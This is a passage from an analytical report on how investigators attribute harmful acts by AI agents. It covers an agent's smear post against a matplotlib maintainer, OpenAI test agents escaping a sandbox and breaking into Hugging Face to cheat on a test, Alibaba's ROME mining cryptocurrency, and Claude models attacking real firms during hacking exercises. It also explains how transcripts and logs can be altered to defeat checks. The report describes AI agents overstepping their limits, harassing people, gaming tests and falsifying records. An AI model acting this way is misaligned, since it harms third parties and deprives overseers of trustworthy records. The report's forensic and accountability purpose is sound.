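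OpenClaw can delete a subagent's entry from the session index after the work ends, depending on its settings. The subagent's transcript often survives, and the parent's call still contains the identifier that links it to the transcript. OpenClaw also keeps a separate list of subagent runs, but by default it clears each entry about an hour after creating it, so a missing entry there is not a sign that someone destroyed evidence.

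OpenClaw has since made some messages written by agents easier to recognise. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, the software still stores a message from one session to another under the "user" label, because model providers expect that format. But it now adds a marker to show that the message did not come from the user and, where possible, which session sent it. The documentation describes this marker for messages between sessions, but a subagent's opening task goes through a different tool, so the session links remain the safer check.

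### Scheduled actions and signs of tampering

A scheduled task can run once, at fixed intervals or by the calendar, either in the agent's main session or in a session of its own. An investigator who reads only the main transcript may therefore miss an act. The run history shows which task started the act, but either a person or the agent could have created that task. If the agent created it with a tool call, the transcript should contain that call and any message that came before it.

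Gruber and Hilgert found that the same request for a reminder could lead the agent either to create a scheduled task or to add a line to HEARTBEAT.md, the list of things to do at each heartbeat. An investigator has to check both places and can't infer anything about what the user wanted from which one the agent used.

HEARTBEAT.md can also point to instructions that someone else controls, such as the checklist on Moltbook's server. In instructions quoted by Zerhoudi and colleagues, Moltbook urged agents to "be the friend who shows up". The operator's copy of HEARTBEAT.md would hold only the address, and Moltbook could change the instructions without the operator knowing. The instructions the agent followed on a given day would be in the transcript, among the results of its tool calls.

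The most useful comparison for detecting tampering is between the transcripts and the runtime log. OpenClaw writes each tool call to both under the same identifier, so a call that appears only in the log suggests that someone edited the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert released a free program that makes this comparison. OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old whenever it starts up or its logging settings change, so an investigator has to work quickly. Deleted sessions last longer because OpenClaw removes them from the index and renames their transcripts but leaves the text on the disk.

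A careful operator can defeat these checks by editing the log and the transcript together. The agent may be able to do the same, since both are ordinary files and OpenClaw can run commands on the machine unless the operator restricts it.

Even untouched records don't show exactly what the model read. The agent's personality and memory files change over time, and OpenClaw condenses long conversations into summaries and adjusts the history before sending it to the model. Edits the agent made to its files appear in the transcript as tool calls, but edits a person made in a text editor do not.

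### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, identified the proposal as pull request 31132, a response to a task labelled "Good first issue". The maintainers had set the task aside for beginners to learn on, and their rules required every new contribution to involve a person who understood the change. Shambaugh recognised the contributor as an AI agent and closed the request.

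The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and posted a link to it on the closed request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) writes that the agent had researched his past contributions and searched for personal information about him. In the post, it accused him of prejudice, speculated that he was insecure and afraid of competition, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but kept proposing code to other projects. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the attack to February 11 and lists both the operator and the model as unidentified.

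Some of the press coverage was unreliable. 404 Media reported in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that Ars Technica had withdrawn its story because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up. Shambaugh's own four posts are therefore the best source for the case, though he was the victim and relied on what the agent and its operator published.

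### What the public traces supported

In his first post, Shambaugh thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him. In his second, he gave more weight to the possibility that a person had ordered the attack or written a general instruction to retaliate. He asked for help analysing the account's activity, and a reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract it from GitHub.

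The data showed the account working at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to the following Friday morning. The attack came eight hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. The round-the-clock activity is good evidence that software was running the account, since a person would have needed sleep. But a person could have ordered the attack with one private message during those first eight hours, and the public activity would have looked the same. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but found that it mostly reflected when American users were awake, because the agent was often replying to them.

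The posts also don't show whether the agent or its operator decided to write them. They had typical features of AI text, and the agent had researched and published two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand. That is strong evidence that a model wrote them, but an operator who typed "write something about this man" would have got the same result.

The agent also said in a GitHub comment that it had received guidance to work out issues with maintainers and not "waste tokens arguing", but only after the matplotlib incident. If true, this would mean that the operator corrected the agent's behaviour afterwards and had not ordered it. However, in the same comment the agent named the person who had deployed it as "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which was the agent's own name and account. Shambaugh thought the comment confused and gave it little weight.

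### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, in a post on the agent's blog. The writer's access to the blog is decent evidence that they controlled the agent, but it doesn't show that the rest of the post was true. Shambaugh quotes the operator's account at length in his fourth post.

The operator described the project as a social experiment. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The operator told it to schedule its own reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions and finding new projects, and to blog often about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed that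 their only reply to the agent's reports of criticism was "you should act more professional".

Between two denials, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The word "not" is probably missing, since the rest of the account describes leaving the replies to the agent. Shambaugh also read the passage as a denial. A transcript would settle the matter, but the operator did not publish one.

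With this account in hand, Shambaugh estimated the odds of three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh listed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without an order, review or approval | 75% | The 59-hour stretch, the AI-style text, the apology, the operator's denial, and a personality file that fits the attack |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | An anonymous operator whose story nobody can check, no private logs, six days of silence, and possible motives such as attention |
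| No agent existed, and a person wrote the attack or got it from a chatbot | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and reports of people posing as agents on Moltbook |

These are one well-informed person's judgements, not calculated results. Some of the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. As evidence that a person might pose as an agent, Shambaugh cited Li's research as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from people, but the 54% was the share of accounts with irregular posting times.

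Shambaugh also argued that the agent's apology is evidence against the operator being malicious. But the apology may have been a response to the operator, who told the agent "you should act more professional" after it reported the criticism. In that case, the apology is better evidence of how the operator reacted to the attack than of how the attack began.

### How much the account settles

The operator's denial is weak evidence because the operator had an obvious interest in denying the order. If an operator who had not ordered the attack would always deny ordering it, and one who had would deny it 80% of the time, the denial would raise a 50% chance that the agent acted without an order to only 56%.

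The operator admitted to barely supervising the agent, and people usually give more credit to embarrassing admissions. But neglect is a much smaller fault than ordering a smear, so a guilty operator might admit to neglect to hide having ordered the attack. The operator also did not explain why the agent kept running for six days afterward.

The operator's account also differs from the agent's. The operator claimed to have answered the reports of criticism with a single remark about professionalism, but the agent had described advice on working out issues and saving tokens. The agent may have paraphrased badly or made the advice up. The operator may also have sent it later in response to something else, or given more guidance than they admitted in the statement.

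The agent published a post about its own configuration that included the same personality file without its last several lines. This adds little support, because an operator who had invented the file could have installed it before the agent wrote the post. The missing lines matter less than they might seem to, because the file ends with a passage inviting the agent to edit it, and OpenClaw's default personality file has the same invitation.

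The operator admitted switching between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An investigator would have to find out which company's model was in use during the attack and then ask that company for its records. A government could use the same arrangement to disguise an attack at almost no cost.

### Personality files as a form of direction

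An OpenClaw agent's personality is written in a text file called SOUL.md. According to *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw inserts this file and the other workspace files into the model's context on every turn. The text can therefore influence an act while the operator is absent, and a line someone wrote weeks earlier may matter much more than the most recent human message.

Rathbun's file did not mention Shambaugh, matplotlib or retaliation. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and this advice: "Don’t let humans or AI bully or intimidate you. Push back when necessary." A section headed "The Only Real Rule" began "Don't be an asshole". The attack fits the advice about pushing back but is hard to reconcile with the rule, so the agent was not simply carrying out its file.

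Standing text can direct an agent to very different degrees. "If a maintainer refuses your code, write a post attacking them" would fix the method and target in advance, leaving only the wording to the model. "Push back when necessary" calls for some response but leaves the model to decide who has earned it and what form it takes. Calling the agent a god doesn't tell it to do anything, though it may make an angry response more likely.

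If the operator's account is true, the operator set the goal of getting code into scientific projects, and the model chose the target and the method on its own initiative. It targeted Shambaugh because he had refused the code, and it used a blog the operator had provided. In Gruber and Hilgert's terms, the attack falls somewhere between an act the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction and one it started itself. The operator was still partly responsible for the result because of the file and the instruction "you respond, dont ask me".

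This assumes that the operator wrote the file. OpenClaw's default version includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", and the agent can rewrite the file while it works. Shambaugh thought the operator had most likely written several lines and the agent had added or changed others. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The file also included an instruction to inform the user of any changes, so if the agent followed it, the operator should have been notified of any edits.

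The text contains a few weak clues to who wrote it. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", a mistake more typical of a person than of a model. In the copy that Shambaugh published, the "Don't stand down" passage has curly apostrophes, while the rest of the file has straight ones. Shambaugh took curly apostrophes in the operator's statement as a sign that it came from a word processor, and the same reasoning would suggest that a person pasted this passage in. But models can produce curly apostrophes too, and the agent could have copied the passage from a website.

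*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* describes the Rathbun case as documented personality drift, and for that reason did not let its own agents edit their SOUL.md files. The precaution is sensible, but Shambaugh had listed drift through self-editing as only one possibility. In one part of the experiment, the agents differed only in their personality files. A similar comparison between Rathbun's file and the default could show whether its wording makes attacks more likely, but it would need to use the right model, which nobody has identified.

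### What the machine could still answer

SOUL.md is also not the only file that could have contained an order. OpenClaw keeps an agent's main working rules in AGENTS.md, and a standing instruction to retaliate would fit there as easily. The operator's machine could settle most of the open questions in the Rathbun case, provided its records were intact:

| Question | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Did the operator ask for the attack? | The operator's messages between the refusal and the blog post |
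| Was there a general order to retaliate? | AGENTS.md, memory notes and earlier messages |
| Did a scheduled task start the attack? | The task's run history, and its session if it had one |
| Who wrote "Don't stand down"? | File edits in every transcript, including those of subagents |
| Which model wrote the post? | The session settings and any record of a model change |
| What guidance came afterwards? | The operator's messages after the agent reported the criticism |

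The subagents' transcripts matter because, as *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* notes, a subagent started under its parent's identity works in the same folder as the parent. If a transcript contained a tool call that added "Don't stand down", the agent made the edit, and the messages before it would show whether the operator had asked for it. If a complete set of transcripts contained no such call, a person very probably typed the line. If the set were incomplete, the absence of a call would not settle who added the line.

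The answers would also depend on trusting the operator's copy. OpenClaw may have deleted the runtime log from the night of the attack by the time the operator came forward, since a single restart after the first day would have deleted it. Anyone checking the transcript for missing tool calls would then need records from outside the machine, such as the model providers' copies of the requests.

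## Matching two sets of logs: the Hugging Face intrusion and Alibaba's ROME

Nobody has compared the Rathbun operator's records with those of the companies whose models the agent used. Hugging Face and OpenAI did make that kind of comparison in July 2026. Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, had a detailed log of a break-in by an unknown attacker. OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents responsible but didn't realise this until a week after the break-in ended. Hugging Face's log was enough to show that AI agents had carried out the break-in, but only OpenAI's transcripts could show what people had told those agents to do.

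### A test that left its sandbox

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each exercise, an agent has to break into an assigned program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with no direct internet access. They got out through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They then took over a machine at the cloud company Modal that a customer had left open without a login, and used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face.

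OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the main events as follows:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 26–27 | In an earlier test run, agents take control of the package server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the run continue |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the server and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start leaving each other messages on the server |
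| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare findings and connect the two investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

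Hugging Face's reconstruction starts at 02:28 UTC on July 9, two days before the break-in itself, because it includes the agents' activity on the Modal machine. By July 13, the agents had gained administrator access to parts of Hugging Face's network and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to hold material for tests like ExploitGym.

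### What Hugging Face could tell from its side

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company saw many thousands of separate actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, and control channels that kept moving between public web services. The attacker's software looked like a framework for automated security research. These are good reasons to think agents carried out the attack, but a criminal gang or an intelligence service could still have picked the target, as people did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

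Hugging Face also could not identify the model. It considered a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a downloadable model with no restrictions, but most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model whose safeguards OpenAI itself had switched off for the test. Comparing two explanations, as the Forensic Science Regulator recommends, doesn't help if the true one is a third that nobody has considered.

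This uncertainty remains even though Hugging Face had far better evidence than most victims. While its staff were shutting the agents out, they recovered logs that the agents had left on the Modal machine. The agents had split up and encrypted much of their material. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face's longer account published on July 27, describes how the company investigated with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model it ran on its own computers. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the material, and Hugging Face then matched the recovered commands to its own server records.

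Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, counts 17,613 actions, most of which failed, in about 6,280 clusters. It is closer to an operator's log than to the server records a victim normally has, though it includes the agents' commands but not the prompts behind them.

The agents' choice of files was perhaps the best clue to their purpose. Few criminals would break into a company and open only five customer datasets, all apparently related to hacking exercises. Hugging Face concluded in its July 27 account that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on a test. By then, OpenAI had announced that its models were trying to solve an evaluation, so Hugging Face's conclusion is not independent evidence. The agents also collected database passwords, source code and tokens for the company's messaging platform, which any spy would want.

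Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who co-wrote the July 27 account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira noticed that the agent had made every destructive request to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the result. This suggests caution, but a human spy trying to avoid detection would also be cautious.

### Three matching identifiers

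OpenAI discovered its connection to the Hugging Face break-in while investigating a July 19 alert about unusual activity on its own package server. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and also found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been leaving files. On July 20, they found Hugging Face logins among those files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) calls this the best detail in the story, because OpenAI learned it was responsible by reporting the problem to its own victim.

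Hugging Face then added two more matches. It had seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its investigation.

The three matches together left little doubt, but none would have been conclusive alone. Some of the logins the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where another intruder could have found them. An attacker who had broken into both companies could have left the server name behind, and OpenAI's question on July 17 suggests that it was thinking of itself as a possible victim. The storage account was probably the strongest match, as two unrelated attackers would be unlikely to leave files in the same place.

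A stolen login can work like the canary that Chocron and colleagues proposed, except that nobody has to plant it. The victim knows which logins an intruder took, and a developer can search its records for them. But Hugging Face did not know which developer to ask. It would have had to send the list of stolen logins to every major developer, and if the attacker had used a downloadable model, there might have been no developer's log to search.

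The match also depended on OpenAI looking and telling Hugging Face what it found. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) predicts that there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The evidence Hugging Face had on July 16 could not have prevented one. A Chinese developer would have had to volunteer that the agents were its own, and then persuade American officials that the agents had only been taking a test. A government that had ordered the attack would offer the same excuse, so officials would need to see the transcripts. The developer might refuse to share them because they also reveal how its models work.

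### Why matching the times would have proved little

Matching timestamps are weak evidence that a victim's log and a developer's log record the same activity. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers 17,613 actions over 107 hours and 46 minutes, an average of one every 22 seconds. If the actions were evenly spread, any moment in that period would fall within 11 seconds of one, so the log of an agent doing unrelated work at another company would match almost perfectly. The actions actually came in bursts, with a peak on the third day, but any other system that was busy at the same hours would still produce thousands of false matches.

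Rare events are much more useful. The next table gives the times of three turning points, first from OpenAI's list of key events and then from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave access to its records to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

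| Event (UTC) | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents find working Hugging Face logins | July 10, 09:41 | About 09:40 |
| A Hugging Face server reveals internal data | July 11, 04:38 | About 04:40 |
| Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine | July 11, 16:07 | About 16:00 |

Suppose Hugging Face's servers recorded the second and third events at the same times. An investigator could look for transcripts in which an agent receives internal data at 04:38, and would find very few. Even if one company's clock were wrong or set to another time zone, the gap between the two events would still be 11 hours and 29 minutes in both logs.

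Both columns of the table come from OpenAI's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The transcripts the investigators received gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to reconstruct these, and they checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI retrieved exact times. Even with an agent's complete transcripts, a developer may therefore need days of work before it can compare them with a victim's log.

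The start times also differ by about six hours. The first action Hugging Face recorded was at 02:28 on July 9, but OpenAI dates the agents' first successful command on the Modal machine to 08:30. The earlier entries may be failed attempts, which Hugging Face would have counted and OpenAI would have left out.

Even a perfect match between the two sets of logs would only identify the agent that carried out an act. Investigators had to read what the agent had been told to find out whether a person had asked for the act.

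### What OpenAI's records added

Wijk and colleagues found that all or nearly all the agents involved had started with an ordinary ExploitGym task. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. This is stronger evidence of initiative than a prompt that doesn't mention the act, because people had given the agents a rule and the agents discussed at length how to get around it.

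OpenAI found that agents inferred for themselves that Hugging Face might hold material relevant to the test. In the transcripts, at about 08:00 on July 9, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked other agents whether anyone had a login. The next day a second agent, 38148c, found logins and shared them, and early on July 11 it worked out how to get a Hugging Face server to expose internal data. Hundreds of other agents then stopped what they were doing and joined in.

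According to Wijk and colleagues, the transcripts also show that the agents mainly wanted Hugging Face's files for clues about how they would be graded. Hugging Face and OpenAI both describe them as trying to steal the answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and passed. The agents were wrong about the grader, but they knew whose systems they were entering and recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

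OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking requests in its products, to find out the most its models could do. It also left out the standing instructions its coding agent normally receives and the second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, restoring the product's software and instructions could cut the rate at which models attacked systems outside the exercise by more than 99%. The conditions people chose evidently made the attack much more likely, though they included no instruction to attack anyone.

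**The message board.** The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found that they could leave messages on the package server, which all of them could reach. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13, and about 700 took part in the attack. PHASEONE10841 started the main board to ask for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Such tasks seem to have driven much of the activity. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)).

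The board makes it harder to tell who gave the orders. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of them on. Of 30 transcripts the investigators picked at random, nine contained work that could be traced back to this agent. Someone who read only one of those nine would see an agent following an instruction, but another model had written that instruction, as with OpenClaw's subagents.

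A person could have posted an order on the board, since anyone with access could post under any name. Wijk and colleagues could trace virtually any message they looked up to the agent that wrote it. From a sample of 100 messages, they also concluded that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95% of the messages on the board. A sample that size would probably miss a single human order among more than 60,000 messages. Better evidence comes from PHASEONE10841's own reasoning, which contains the proposal to look for Hugging Face logins before it appears on the board.

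On June 27, nearly two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued until the server failed on July 4. Staff then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the message board was. OpenAI blocked the agents' known routes and restarted the tests on July 7, but by the next day agents had found a new way out.

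The agents' written reasoning was also available the whole time. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

### Who made each choice

| Choice | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Goal: complete the assigned exercise | People |
| Conditions: safeguards off, long runs, thousands of agents sharing a server | People |
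| Rule: use only the specified flaw | People set it, and the models broke it |
| Target: Hugging Face | The models |
| Method: exposed logins, then flaws in Hugging Face's own systems | The models |
| Steps | The models |

OpenAI set the agents the goal of breaking into the assigned program, but they pursued the slightly different goal of getting a passing score by any means, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that similar cheating had increased during the training of the model behind most of the attack, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. This helps explain why the agents acted as they did, but rewarding a model for cheating on a different task did not amount to choosing Hugging Face as a target.

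The on-call team's decision is the closest thing in the record to human approval. The team knew that agents were exchanging messages and using the server as a way into the network, and let them continue. One could reasonably call this approval of those acts for that run, but it did not extend to an attack on another company in a later run, which nobody had suggested to the team. The target and method were therefore the models' own initiative under the definition used here, although OpenAI is responsible for the conditions in which they acted.

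"The models" is shorthand, since most of the 700 agents did not think of targeting Hugging Face themselves. Of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. At least one agent refused after concluding that another's uploads were malicious, so joining was not automatic. An agent that joined because others asked still chose to break its rules, but it had less to do with the choice of target than PHASEONE10841 did.

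Agents had also used exposed Hugging Face logins in May, during training runs with unrelated tasks. OpenAI found no evidence connecting these events to the July attack. If they were unconnected, agents turned to Hugging Face on separate occasions without being told to, which would be hard to explain as the work of one employee with a grudge.

### Limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI had an interest in showing that no employee had ordered the attack, just as the Rathbun operator had an interest in denying responsibility. But OpenAI let outsiders read its transcripts. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

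The investigators had limited access. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, on topics such as the prompts, the sequence of events and the agents' reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the findings that OpenAI defined the period they would examine. It formally began on June 26, but virtually every transcript they read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the events in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after July 13, how training had produced the behaviour, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators therefore could not check the company's account of why staff let the June run continue.

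OpenAI selected the transcripts with keyword searches and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about the text.

There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. These weaknesses affect the finer points of motive more than the finding about the prompts, which a person can check by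 reading the prompts.

Some agents had also tampered with the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to deceive a grader they imagined, and the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Still, a more skilful agent could leave a developer with a false record of what it did. Hugging Face's server logs would then be a valuable check, because a false entry in OpenAI's transcript would not change them. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the grader to read it.

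### ROME: one company with both logs

Timestamps did help in an earlier case, in which one organisation held all the records. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a joint team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME, an AI agent for programming and similar work. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. During this stage, the model ran code in sandboxes on Alibaba's servers.

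Alibaba's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was trying to reach internal systems, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or a break-in from outside, but the alarms kept returning at irregular intervals across several training runs.

The team worked out the cause in three steps:

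1. It compared the times of the firewall alarms with its records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.
2. It read the model's logs for those episodes and found the agent starting the tool calls that produced the traffic.
3. It checked the task prompts. They had not asked for these acts, and the tasks did not require them.

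In one case, the agent opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the firewall. It also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

How much the first step proves depends on how often the agent was running code. Suppose there were eight alarms and the agent was running code a fifth of the time. The probability that all eight alarms would coincide with running code by chance is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. If the agent was running code 95% of the time, the probability would be 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the match would be almost no evidence. *Let It Flow* gives neither the number of alarms nor the share of time the agent spent running code. The second step is therefore the stronger evidence, because it connects the traffic to specific commands.

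Alibaba's team did not need to persuade another company to search its records, or to trust that company's findings. A victim outside Alibaba would have seen only an unexplained connection from a Chinese company's server, and would have had good reason to suspect that a person there had made it.

The mining is harder to classify than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked a company nobody had named, but they did it to get a passing score on their assigned test. According to the team, mining cryptocurrency did nothing for ROME's tasks. If the model thought of it unprompted, it chose the goal on its own initiative. The team calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of training, meaning they served some other end, but it does not identify that end or who would have received the money.

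Checking the prompts also cannot rule out prompt injection, because a file that ROME read while coding could have contained an instruction to mine cryptocurrency for whoever planted it. The team later included such malicious files in its safety training, but its account of the incident does not discuss whether ROME had read one, and quotes none of the tool results from just before the mining began.

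## Anthropic's four test incidents: re-running the record to find the cause

Alibaba's team only read ROME's logs and prompts. Anthropic also ran experiments on four incidents it disclosed between July and September 2026. It restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed some of what they had read, and counted how often they acted the same way again. This technique, called resampling, can test an explanation that reading a transcript can only suggest.

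All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The exercises work much like ExploitGym, with the flag hidden in a made-up company's systems. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular both believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and no human messages.

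| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store of Python software, and used a captured login to enter a security company's database | The session timed out while the model prepared another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one; in the most aggressive run, it downloaded user data and deleted an account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
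| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into a third party's machine, collected logins and read one person's details | The model used up its budget |

The prompts show that nobody asked for an attack on a real organisation. But people had told each agent to attack something and had described its surroundings wrongly. Whether a model made a mistake because of its instructions or chose a real victim on its own initiative therefore depends on what it believed about its surroundings, which a log of its actions does not record.

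### Finding seven runs among millions

Anthropic started looking for incidents in its test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by July 24. By the end of July it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything.

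To work quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts, and the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, whose staff had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. The runs included the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and subagent logs. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

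The second scan is much more reassuring than the first, but only about harm done over the internet. The first pass would probably have discarded the transcript of an agent that damaged its own company's internal systems. Finding the four known incidents again is also a fairly easy test, since the scan's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. Anthropic does not report how often Claude misjudged a transcript. If it had wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to check.

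Outsiders had much less evidence. After Anthropic announced the incident, a member of an online group that hunts for traces of AI agents worked out that Mythos 5's package was called mlflow-ui, according to *Edition 14*, a newsletter on AI and security (Hakan, 2026). Without the announcement, someone looking at PyPI would have seen malware from an account with a disposable email address, which is also what an ordinary criminal would leave. Anthropic has since published the transcript of that run, so anyone can now read the reasoning behind the upload.

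### What the models wrote

Anthropic mainly read the transcripts. Mythos 5 found a document saying that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI. It decided to publish malware under that name and wait. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and took hundreds of actions trying to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real machines installed the package. They probably all belonged to security companies that scan new software, and one of them leaked the login that Mythos 5 then used.

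Early in the run, the model wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates on the sites it visited and partly because the date, 2026, looked staged. When the scanners installed its package, it believed they were scripted actors in the exercise.

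In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning. It reported that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now considers the behaviour misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and kept working on the task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no sign that they had pursued any goal beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did.

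The change came partly from a comparison in which Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run, without anything that came before it, to a separate copy of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1%. It described 72% of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, at 66% for the copies and 31% during the run.

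The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet. A person whose employer has promised that everything in a drill is staged will also explain away many signs that it is real. Anthropic's stronger point may be that Mythos 5 never systematically tested the prompt's claim, although its plan had led it to do things that hardly belong in a hacking exercise, such as hunting for cryptocurrency.

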